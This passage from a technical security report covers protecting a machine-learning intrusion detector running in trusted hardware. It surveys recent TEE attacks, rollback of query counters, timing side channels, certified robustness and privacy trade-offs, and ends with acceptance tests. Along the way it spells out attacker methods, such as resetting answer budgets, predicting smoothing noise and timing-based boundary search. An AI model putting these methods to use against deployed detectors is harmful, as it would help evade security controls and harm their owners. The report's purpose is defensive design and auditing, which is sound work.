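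Mior, made public the same week, is more powerful but requires more control. The attacker must control the hypervisor, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. *Mior* (2026) describes how such an attacker can leave part of SEV-SNP's memory protection uninitialized. The researchers could then read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They could also forge its launch fingerprint. They tested one AMD Zen 5 processor and consider the Zen 3 and Zen 4 generations potentially vulnerable.

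Both attacks fall within SEV-SNP's threat model, which assumes that the BIOS, the hypervisor and plug-in devices may all be malicious, according to enclaive's *Threat Model*. AMD lists firmware to mitigate Mior and microcode to mitigate SKYFALL, both dated August 12. It planned to give server makers further updates in November for SKYFALL and December for Mior. Customers get the BIOS update from their server maker, so a protected machine may stay vulnerable for some time after AMD has a fix. Once the fixes are installed, the key service should reject evidence from older versions.

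Similar flaws have appeared every few months. In October 2025, *RMPocalypse* broke all of SEV-SNP's guarantees. Another software-only break followed in April 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). In June, AMD disclosed that a malicious hypervisor could make AMD's security processor read stale data (Thomas-Krenn, *AMD Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026), so attacks that use old memory contents do not always need an interposer. November's advisories also include critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, according to Kovacs's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026).

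| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker gains | Within the vendor's threat model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Device on DDR4 memory | Reading and changing memory on Intel, backdoors on AMD | No |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Device on DDR5 memory | Keys from Intel and AMD machines, including attestation keys | No |
| DDRop (2026) | Control of the server's software, one short visit | Stale memory on Intel and AMD; reading memory and forged attestation on TDX | No |
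| SKYFALL (2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Register contents on AMD, including keys | Yes |
| Mior (2026) | Control of the hypervisor, the BIOS and a plug-in device | Reading and changing memory and forged attestation on AMD | Yes |

### When "out of scope" is a sufficient answer

Intel responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and it gave the same answer about an earlier attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes, as an extra precaution, for a flaw that requires physical access.

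Better memory encryption would be harder to add. According to an explanation quoted in a reader's comment under *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), early enclaves covered at most 256 megabytes and could use stronger encryption, but it would considerably slow today's server chips, which may have to protect terabytes.

Schneier objects that enclaves are meant to resist people with physical access. The Confidential Computing Consortium's analysis supports him, because it lists plug-in attack devices among the threats a TEE should resist. The Consortium's stated aim was to make attacks by the operator uneconomic, but having to spend $159 on parts does not deter anyone who wants a commercial detector. Whether the vendors' answer is good enough still depends on whom the detector's owner is worried about.

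That answer is good enough in a guarded data centre if the owner trusts the company that runs the building. The remaining threats are intruders who take over the hypervisor and remote administrators, and the vendors accept responsibility for both. It fails if the owner distrusts the cloud provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues say an interposer could get into a server through technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery or access compelled by the authorities.

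At a customer's site, physical attacks are hard to rule out because the customer owns the server and can open it at any time. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* points out that chipmakers and users promote TEEs even for servers in remote locations, where physical access is a top threat. A TEE at such a site still keeps out remote intruders and curious administrators, but a security firm should assume that a determined customer can obtain the model weights, and should keep its most valuable models in its own data centre.

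TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* describes chips designed for exposed sites, with a second layer of silicon that detects tampering and stops the device from starting. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028. The example detector's 40 kilobytes of weights could stay inside such a chip, where a memory interposer could not read them.

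### Which guarantees survive

A guarantee survives a hardware break if its proof already allows for what the attacker has gained.

| Guarantee | Attacker reads memory | Attacker restores old memory | Attacker changes the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion certificate without sampling | Holds | Holds only for the model it was computed for | Lost |
| Evasion certificate from smoothing | Holds, unless the attacker learns the noise in advance | Noise may repeat | Lost |
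| Limit on copying through answers | Irrelevant, since the attacker has the model | Budget starts again | Lost |
| Private prediction | Lost | Budget starts again | Lost |
| Differentially private training, done elsewhere | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Authentic verdicts and logs | Lost if the session key leaks | Old settings may return | Lost |

Attacks on trusted hardware first defeat the limits on copying. Copying the example detector exactly from its answers takes at least 320,000 of them, but an attacker who can read the protected memory can copy the detector's 40 kilobytes without any queries. Rate limits, altered scores and query monitoring do not stop that attacker, although they still slow down customers who see only the answers. Withdrawing the key after the detector has been copied does not help, so the owner has to train a replacement, preferably one that makes different mistakes.

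Private prediction fails after an even smaller leak. Its proof assumes that the attacker learns about the training data only from the answers. The system's secret is which of 128 models is the real one, which takes seven bits to specify. Anyone who learns those seven bits and knows how the records were divided can tell with certainty whether any given record was used. With the small leakage allowance of 2⁻³² per answer, the detector would have to give about 21 billion answers, or 24 days' worth, before the total allowance reached seven bits.

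The guarantee from differentially private training still holds after an attack on the hardware, because the weights already contained the noise when they reached the machine. If the model is trained on the same machine, however, an attacker who reads its memory may see the training records themselves, or learn the noise and subtract it. Training elsewhere avoids this. Neither measure protects customers' live traffic, which has to be readable in memory while the detector examines it.

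### Certificates, code and random noise

A certificate against evasion covers every change within its radius, however the attacker found it, so knowing the weights does not weaken it. But an attacker who knows the weights can more easily find malicious flows that have no certificate, or changes just beyond the radius.

Smoothing also depends on the noise being unpredictable. If a detector passes flows with at least 18 benign votes out of 20, a variant at the edge of the certified radius gets through about one time in 5,000. An attacker who has read the state of the random-number generator can calculate the coming votes. Simulating 5,000 rounds of 20 votes takes 100,000 forward passes, or two seconds on one core. If the attacker also controls the order in which flows reach the detector, they can time the variant to coincide with noise that lets it pass, and the signed log will contain a genuine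 "benign" verdict.

Tampering with the noise does more damage. If the noise were always zero, all 200 copies of a flow would be identical and the vote would be unanimous. The detector would then report the maximum radius of 0.456 for every flow, even though that radius would be unproven. In principle, a dropped memory write could have a similar effect by leaving old noise in place for later copies. Nobody appears to have shown this on a detector, and small blocks of data often stay in the processor's cache, where an interposer can't reach them.

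An operator can catch simple failures of this kind by regularly testing a flow on which the votes should split roughly 60 to 40. Unanimous votes on that flow would indicate that the noise is missing.

Such a test is no use if the attacker can change the program, which is sometimes possible without reading it. CISPA, a German research centre, describes StackWarp, an attack that alters how programs run on a protected AMD machine without access to their data. The researchers used it to manipulate programs and bypass authentication. AMD reports in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* that it has released mitigations. An attacker with this ability might evade a detector just by skipping the comparison between the score and the threshold.

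Stump ensembles and Lipschitz networks certify inputs without using noise, so their certificates depend only on correct code and weights. This is another reason to prefer them where the operator might break into the TEE. Robust sketches are more fragile, because their proofs assume that the attacker sees the estimates but not the random signs stored in memory.

### Restored budgets and old models

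A query budget depends on a counter, so anyone who can alter the memory holding the counter can bypass the budget. Suppose the owner of a private-prediction system sets it to stop after 477 million answers, when the limit on membership inference reaches 73.1%. The example detector gives that many answers in 13 hours. An operator who resets the counter every 13 hours can keep the detector answering indefinitely. After 3.4 days, the calculated limit is 100%, but the counter still shows less than a day's use.

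The real situation could be worse, because restoring old memory also erases the system's record of what an attacker could have learned so far. Each answer may then leak more than it is allowed to.

Small budgets are just as easy to reset. If a file scanner permits 100 answers a day, an attacker who resets the counter seven times can collect 793 answers in one day, enough to copy the 100-feature linear rule. If the counter is on an ordinary disk, the operator may not need a hardware flaw, because restoring an old backup also resets it. Starting several copies of the protected machine from one backup would give each copy its own full budget.

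Old data left in memory can also bring back an old model. The detector checks a new model's signature and version when loading it, but if the memory discards some of the writes, old weights remain. The detector could then run the previous model, with mistakes that attackers already know, or an untested, uncertified mixture of old and new weights. The detector can recompute a hash of its weights at intervals. Hashing 40 kilobytes at one gigabyte a second takes 40 microseconds, so a check every second would use 0.004% of a core. These checks detect lasting changes but could miss an attacker who restores the right weights before each check.

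### What a rollback-proof counter costs in time

The count is safest outside the machine, for instance with the key service and its HSM. A file scanner could send a separate request for each verdict, but a flow detector must return verdicts too quickly for that.

A flow detector can instead reserve answers in blocks:

1. The detector asks for permission to give 10,000 answers, enough for one second.
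2. The key service subtracts 10,000 from the remaining budget before it replies.
3. The detector counts down in its own memory and requests the next block when half of the current one is left.

The request then has half a second to complete, and the detector continues to issue verdicts in the meantime. If the detector crashes, it loses at most the unused part of its blocks, which is negligible in a budget of 477 million. Restarting it or restoring a backup yields no extra answers, because those answers have already been deducted from the budget. Copies of the machine share the same budget.

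Blocks do not fully protect against an attacker who can restore memory while the detector is running and so reuse the same block. An expiry time limits the damage. If each block is valid for one second by a clock that the operator cannot slow down, a single core can give at most 50,000 answers from one block instead of 10,000. The owner could allow for this by deducting every answer the hardware could have given from the budget, but this would use up the budget five times as fast.

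### What the running time gives away

A TEE can work exactly as designed and still reveal information through timing. Early stopping is an obvious source, because the number of votes depends on how clearly they agree. When the example detector aims for a radius of 0.1 and checks after 32, 64, 128 and at most 200 votes, four running times are possible:

| Certifying votes | Passes, with 20 to pick the winner | Time on one core |
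|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 | 1.04 ms |
| 64 | 84 | 1.68 ms |
| 128 | 148 | 2.96 ms |
| 200 | 220 | 4.40 ms |

Ignoring abstentions, two verdicts and four response times give eight possible observations, so each answer can carry three bits instead of one. This reduces the minimum number of answers needed to copy the linear rule from 499 to 167. An evader benefits even more. If padding a malicious flow makes the verdict take longer, the flow has probably moved closer to the decision boundary, even if the verdict is still malicious. The evader can use these delays to search for the boundary step by step, which the owner may have hidden the detector's scores to prevent.

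Queues and network delays add noise to the times that remote customers measure, but the differences are at least 0.64 milliseconds, and averaging repeated measurements would remove much of the noise. The machine's operator can measure the times with less noise. AMD's *SNPeek* discusses a toolkit that traces the activity of protected machines and uses machine learning to estimate what leaks. In another advisory, on its Zen processors, AMD acknowledges that loops whose length depends on a secret can cause measurable timing differences. Power use can also leak secrets. AMD describes an attack that recovered parts of encryption keys from power readings taken in software, and refers to a configuration that SEV-SNP supports as a defense.

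Each input to a decision tree follows one path, and an operator who can see which parts of memory the program reads may be able to reconstruct that path. With enough chosen inputs, the paths would reveal the tree's structure. A private-prediction system has a similar weakness if it looks up only the real model's answer, because the location of that answer identifies the model. Reading all 128 answers every time and selecting one with arithmetic avoids this and adds almost no overhead.

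AMD leaves it to programmers to prevent such leaks. Its *TDXRay* (2026), a reply to a study of side channels in protected machines, recommends using constant-time algorithms and avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets.

### Making every verdict take the same time

The detector only needs to delay its verdicts to protect against observers outside the machine. It can stop a vote early but hold the verdict until 4.4 milliseconds have passed, the time the slowest vote needs. Its cores can process other flows in the meantime, so clear cases still occupy 10.4 cores instead of 44. But every verdict is now as slow as the slowest one, which leaves 0.6 milliseconds for queues and transmission. If the TEE slows the model by 20%, the slowest vote misses the deadline unless at least two cores share it.

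Delaying answers does not hide each flow's computing time from the machine's operator, who can see when the cores are busy. Hiding it requires running all 220 passes for every flow, which gives up everything that early stopping saves. Running every pass also prevents an attacker from slowing the detector down with borderline flows.

A fixed vote of 32 copies would be a good compromise. Including the 20 initial votes, it always takes 52 passes, or 1.04 milliseconds, and keeps 10.4 cores busy. Because the detector checks the result only once, it can certify a radius of 0.1 even if two of the 32 copies disagree. A flow whose noisy copies agree 99% of the time would pass this test in 99.6% of cases, and one with 95% agreement would pass in 79%. Flows that fail get no certificate at that radius, though a longer vote would certify many of them.

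Other models vary widely in how much extra computation they need to do the same work for every input. Small neural networks and stump ensembles need little change because they already perform the same multiplications or comparisons each time. A full decision tree with ten levels contains 1,023 comparisons, but an ordinary run makes only ten, so making all of them would take about 100 times as long. A forest that normally takes one microsecond would then take about 0.1 milliseconds, which is well within the deadline but would fully occupy one core at 10,000 flows a second.

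## A complete design with its latency sum and acceptance tests

The example detector runs in a confidential virtual machine on an ordinary processor. The company's own sensor sends it encrypted flow records. The detector returns a label with an authentication tag, which the firewall checks before acting. The HSM, private training and label-only answers do not delay the verdict.

Randomized smoothing alone misses the deadline if the full vote runs on one core in the TEE. The vote's 220 passes take 4.4 milliseconds, and the 20% allowance for the TEE raises that to 5.28 milliseconds. An operator can spread each vote over four cores, cut it to 70 passes, or replace it with a deterministic certificate that needs a single pass.

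| Delay in milliseconds | Full vote, one core | Full vote, four cores | 70 passes, one core | One-pass certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering the record and the verdict | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Decrypting the record, tagging the verdict | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Average wait for free cores | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Under 0.01 |
| Dividing the vote among cores | None | 0.05 | None | None |
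| Running the model | 5.28 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 0.02 |
| **Total** | **5.60** | **1.69** | **2.00** | **0.25** |
| Cores needed to stay at or below 80% load | 66 | 68 | 21 | 1 |
| Largest burst that idle cores can judge in time | None | 51 flows | 42 flows | 199 flows |
| Largest certified radius | 0.456 | 0.456 | 0.283 | Differs by flow |

*The times for delivery, decryption and dividing the vote are assumptions for equipment in one building. The waits are rounded up. The radii in the first three columns are for σ = 0.25 and unanimous votes.*

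All three repairs meet the deadline on average, but they need different numbers of cores to handle bursts. If 300 flows become ready at once, the one-pass design needs two cores to classify them all in time, the 70-pass design needs 150, and the four-core design needs 400.

The four-core design also depends on a shared queue that sends each flow to whichever four cores are free. If the software instead assigned flows at random to 17 fixed groups of four cores, the average wait would rise to 2.3 milliseconds. The average total latency would still be under 4 milliseconds, but almost a quarter of the verdicts would be late.

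### What the cheaper repairs give up

Cutting the vote to 70 passes leaves 50 votes for the certificate. Whether that is enough depends on how many features an attacker changes. Li calculates that a radius of ε√n covers a change of up to ε in each of n features at once. For a change of 0.05 in 14 features, the radius is 0.187, well below the 0.283 that 50 unanimous votes can certify. With 200 votes, Li's two models certified a radius of at least 0.187, with the correct label, for 69% and 55% of flows in CIC-IDS-2018.

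Fewer votes also leave less room for disagreement. To certify a radius of 0.187, at most two of 50 votes can differ from the majority, compared with about 27 of 200. A flow whose noisy copies get the same label 95% of the time would almost always get this certificate with 200 votes, but only about 54% of the time with 50. Using 50 votes therefore suits a detector whose votes are nearly always unanimous.

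A deterministic certificate requires no sampling. *Robust Privacy* (2026) contrasts such methods, which calculate a conservative bound on the model's behavior, with smoothing, whose certificates have a small chosen probability of being wrong. Besides the stump ensembles and Lipschitz networks described earlier, one option is interval bound propagation, which replaces each feature with a range. Suppose a detector flags a flow when 2a − b is above zero. If a can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, so the flow stays flagged. A neural network repeats this calculation layer by layer. Tracking both ends of each range takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, or 0.05 milliseconds in the TEE. Interval bound propagation also allows a separate limit for each feature, in that feature's own units.

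This method lowers accuracy because the ranges widen with each layer and training has to keep them narrow. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, trained image classifiers this way. On photographs of faces, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 85.8%, and only 36.8% of test images were both correctly classified and certified. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 86.3%, with 74.2% certified. A detector with a few dozen features and two labels has an easier task, so an operator should try a deterministic certificate first. If the resulting detector misses too many attacks, the 70-pass vote is the next choice. The four-core design makes sense only for an operator who needs the larger radius and can pay for three times as many cores.

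### A fast verdict with a certified review

Another way to meet the deadline is to let a fast model decide at once and have a certified model review the decision. If the fast model passes a flow, the firewall still cuts it off when the certified model's full vote finishes within 100 milliseconds and comes out malicious or too close to call.

For a malicious flow with a certificate, the guarantee covers the decision to cut it off, because no change within the radius can turn the vote benign, but not the packets that have already gone through. At 10 Mbit/s, a sender can transmit 125 kilobytes in 100 milliseconds, and a one-packet flow is over before the review ends. The certificate also applies only to the features the reviewer used, so if the reviewer waits for more packets, the certificate does not cover the eight-packet version that the fast model classified.

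Reviewing every flow still keeps 52.8 cores busy, since a later deadline does not reduce the work. Reviewing only the flows on which the fast model is unsure would take far fewer cores, but it would leave every confident "benign" verdict without a certificate, and an evader needs only one such verdict. Reviewing a random tenth of all flows is better if the sender cannot predict which flows will be chosen. This keeps 5.3 cores busy, and the sample includes a given malicious flow 10% of the time and at least one of ten such flows 65% of the time.

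If the firewall blocks a flow whenever either model classifies it as malicious, the certified model's malicious verdicts keep their guarantee regardless of the fast model's output. The guarantee no longer holds for the certified model's benign verdicts, because a small change to a harmless flow might make the fast model flag it. A threat detector usually needs the guarantee more for malicious verdicts than for benign ones.

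A tempting alternative is a cascade, which tries several certified models in turn and uses the first answer that comes with a certificate. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove that the combined certificate can be false even if every model's own certificate is correct. Their counterexample needs only two models:

1. Model A calls a flow benign but cannot certify it. Model B certifies it as malicious, so the cascade blocks it and reports a certificate.
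2. The attacker makes a small change, within the certified radius. Model A still calls the flow benign and can now certify it.
3. The cascade uses Model A's answer and passes the flow.

The two models disagreed from the start, and neither changed its verdict. The attacker only changed which model's verdict the cascade returned. In tests on image classifiers, Mangal and colleagues found successful attacks for up to 88% of the inputs that a cascade had labelled correctly and certified. One cascade had a reported certified accuracy of 97%, but its accuracy under attack was only 11%.

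Weighted voting has been proposed as a sound replacement for the cascade. With three equally weighted models, two certified malicious verdicts are enough to certify the combined verdict, because those two models will still outvote the third after any change within the certified radius. However, all three models have to run on every flow, so weighted voting loses the computation the cascade saved by skipping models.

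### Robust training can expose training records

The design so far treats each guarantee separately, but defences can interfere with each other. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Szyller and Asokan, 2022) says that two defences conflict if using both lowers the model's accuracy, or either defence's own measure of success, by more than an acceptable amount.

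Training against evasion can make membership inference easier. Song and colleagues tested six training methods, three of which provide certificates. Training on generated attacks, the most common method, raised the success rate of membership inference on CIFAR-10 from 57.4% to 75.7%. Interval bound propagation raised it from 55.9% to 76.1% on face images.

This happens because such training makes verdicts more stable around the training records than around new ones. The robust CIFAR-10 model withstood attacks on 96% of its training images and 47% of its test images. An attacker can therefore test whether a record was in the training set by altering it slightly and checking whether the model stays confident. Stronger protection leaked more, with the membership attack's success rate rising from 66.5% to 75.7% as the size of the changes used in training quadrupled.

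On Fashion-MNIST, certified training did not increase leakage. Those models fitted even their training data poorly, so an attacker had little difference between training data and other data to exploit. A small detector trained on millions of flows may behave similarly, though its few incident records could still stand out. Song and colleagues did not test training with random noise, which smoothing uses, so an operator has to measure its effect on leakage.

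Reducing leakage can also weaken robustness. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, studied attackers who have a face-recognition model's weights and try to reconstruct the people it was trained on. Across three defences, each percentage-point reduction in leakage came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points in accuracy under evasion attacks, depending on how much the attacker changed the input. When they trained a model to rely on fragile features, successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same relationship for a wider range of defences and common training techniques. This tradeoff matters less for traffic flows than for faces, because a typical example of a traffic class usually identifies nobody.

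### Private training and certified accuracy

Private training can also make evasion easier. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains that limiting each record's influence and adding noise slow learning and can leave a less smooth decision boundary. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives a term in the error under attack that comes from the privacy noise and grows with the square root of the number of training steps. When *DeMem* (2024) added differential privacy to training on generated attacks, accuracy fell severely with and without an attack. The same paper notes that nobody has proved such a trade-off unavoidable.

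For certificates based on smoothing, most of the loss turns out to be avoidable. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, trained image classifiers with ε = 3 and measured certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25:

| Training | Handwritten digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 55.5% | 9.5% |
| Private | 88.3% | 53.2% | 3.3% |
| Private, with noisy copies of each record | 95.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |

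*Results of Wu and colleagues for σ = 0.25.*

Private training alone raised certified accuracy on one dataset and lowered it on two. Adding noisy copies raised it by far more than private training lowered it. But the ordinary models had no noisy copies, so the table does not show how much private training reduces the certified accuracy of a model that already trains with noise.

The copies need not weaken the privacy guarantee. Wu and colleagues average the weight changes from a record and all its copies before shrinking the average to the fixed limit, so the copies don't increase the record's influence, whereas SMOTE does. Smoothing the finished model uses no more of the privacy budget. Random noise is the better choice here because it worked about as well as generated attacks and took less time to train with.

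At ε = 3, the formal limit on membership inference is 95.3%, so these experiments combine good certificates with a weak privacy guarantee. Wu and colleagues also found that after private training, the model reacted very sharply to small changes in some inputs. They suspect that these inputs are rare examples whose influence the training reduced. In a detector, those examples could be the rarest attacks.

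The two kinds of noise can support a single guarantee. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) analyses noisy training and noisy testing as one random procedure, so the guarantee can cover an attacker who alters both training records and the final input. Someone who sends traffic to a detector that later retrains on it is in this position.

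### Ownership marks conflict with both

Owners who want to recognize a stolen model can plant a watermark, a set of unusual training inputs with deliberately wrong labels that a copy should reproduce. They can also make subtle changes to ordinary training data, or use dataset inference, which compares how far the suspect's decision boundaries lie from the owner's training records. Szyller and Asokan tested all three with private training at ε = 3 and with training on generated attacks:

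| Ownership test on CIFAR-10 | With private training | With training on generated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Correct responses fall from 97% to 12% | Watermark survives, but accuracy under attack falls from 82% to 65% |
| Marked training data | Signal falls slightly, from 0.202 to 0.19 | Signal disappears, from 0.202 to 0.003 |
| Dataset inference | Works | Works |

The watermark fails under private training because it depends on the model memorizing a few odd examples, which differential privacy is designed to prevent. It failed on CIFAR-10, where the private models were only 38% accurate, but also on handwritten digits, where accuracy was 97%. Training the watermark without privacy noise restored it on the digits, though Szyller and Asokan doubt that the whole model still counts as private.

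Dataset inference avoids these conflicts, but it has mistakenly identified independently trained models as copies when their training data came from the same distribution, even without shared records. This rules it out for detectors trained on similar public traffic.

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) offers a way to predict some of these problems. Defences applied at different stages conflict if one relies on a weakness that the other removes. A watermark planted in the training data works like a small poisoning attack, so a filter against poisoning may remove it. Asokan's 2025 review, *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, still described using several defences at once as insufficiently explored. For the example detector, it is sensible to leave out the watermark and rely on signed model files and access records to trace a theft.

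### Acceptance tests

Because defences interfere with each other, a buyer should run every test on the same finished build with all the defences switched on. A seller who reports certified accuracy for one model and privacy for another has not shown that any single model offers both.

Latency tests need a program that sends flows on a fixed schedule. If the program waits for each verdict before sending the next flow, a slow detector reduces its own load and the queue never builds up. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one verdict in 1,000 is late, a tester needs about 3,000 independent verdicts with none late. The example detector produces that many in 0.3 seconds, but verdicts within one burst are not independent, so the test should run for hours and include quiet periods, bursts and a model update.

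An auditor can check a certified radius from the raw vote counts. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, gives the general formula as (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where p is the winner's share and q is the runner-up's. With two labels this equals the σΦ⁻¹(p) used here. With 50 votes, σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, the radius cannot exceed 0.283, so any larger reported value is a mistake. The auditor should also alter real packets and recalculate all the features, because changing the feature list directly would miss any effects on features outside the certificate.

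The abstention rate needs to be measured on the buyer's own traffic. With the same method and noise level, Li's detectors abstained on 0% to 14% of flows in two datasets but on 60% and 78% of flows in RT-IoT2022.

The usual test for membership inference is the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). The auditor trains similar models with and without a given record, then checks which group's outputs the detector's output on that record more closely resembles. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) describes a toolkit that includes LiRA. Published results disagree about how strong the attack is. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) finds that attacks are much more effective with a separate threshold for each record than with one threshold for all. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds the attack weaker and less reliable when models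 do not overfit and the attacker has to set thresholds without the target's data. An auditor should use separate thresholds and concentrate on incident records, because overestimating the risk to those records is safer than underestimating it.

The numbers in the following tests are for the example detector, except for the limit on answers, which suits a file scanner.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | Measurement to repeat | Sign of failure |
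|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts arrive within 5 ms at 10,000 flows a second | All measured delays, with the number of cores, TEE settings and votes | Replay peak traffic and a burst of 300 flows; time each verdict at the firewall | More than 1 in 1,000 late, or results that omit late and dropped flows |
| Changing the average packet length by up to 283 bytes cannot alter a certified verdict | σ, confidence level, feature scaling, list of covered features, raw vote counts | Recalculate radii; alter real packets within the limit and repeat the vote with 10,000 copies | An impossible radius, a changed verdict, or changes in features that the certificate holds fixed |
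| No traffic passes without a verdict | Rules for abstentions, full queues and late verdicts | Send borderline flows, then overload the detector | Unjudged traffic gets through, or abstentions are far more common than reported |
| Response times do not reveal how close a vote was | Number of passes for each kind of flow | Compare times for clear and borderline flows | A consistent difference |
| Each client receives at most 100 answers a day | Location of the counter, full contents of a response | Count answers across restarts, restored backups and a second account | A 101st answer, or scores hidden in message headers |
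| Training satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 | Definition of one record, δ, noise level, number of steps, earlier model releases | Run LiRA on incident records, half of them from the training set | Success clearly above 73.1%, or artificial records missing from the privacy calculation |
| The owner can recognize a stolen copy | Results on independently built models | Test a model trained separately on the same public traffic | The test identifies it as a copy |
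| The certificates belong to the model in use | Signed hash of the weights, scaling, threshold and σ | Compare hashes, then try to install the previous signed version | Hashes differ, or the old version runs |
| Only a recently attested TEE holds valid keys | Verifier's rules, minimum firmware versions, key lifetimes | Submit old evidence, evidence with an empty data field and evidence relayed from another machine; then block the verifier | The service releases a key, or valid verdicts continue for more than an hour after the block |
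| The log is complete | Signed roots held by an outside party | Delete one record, then a whole second | The log still passes verification |
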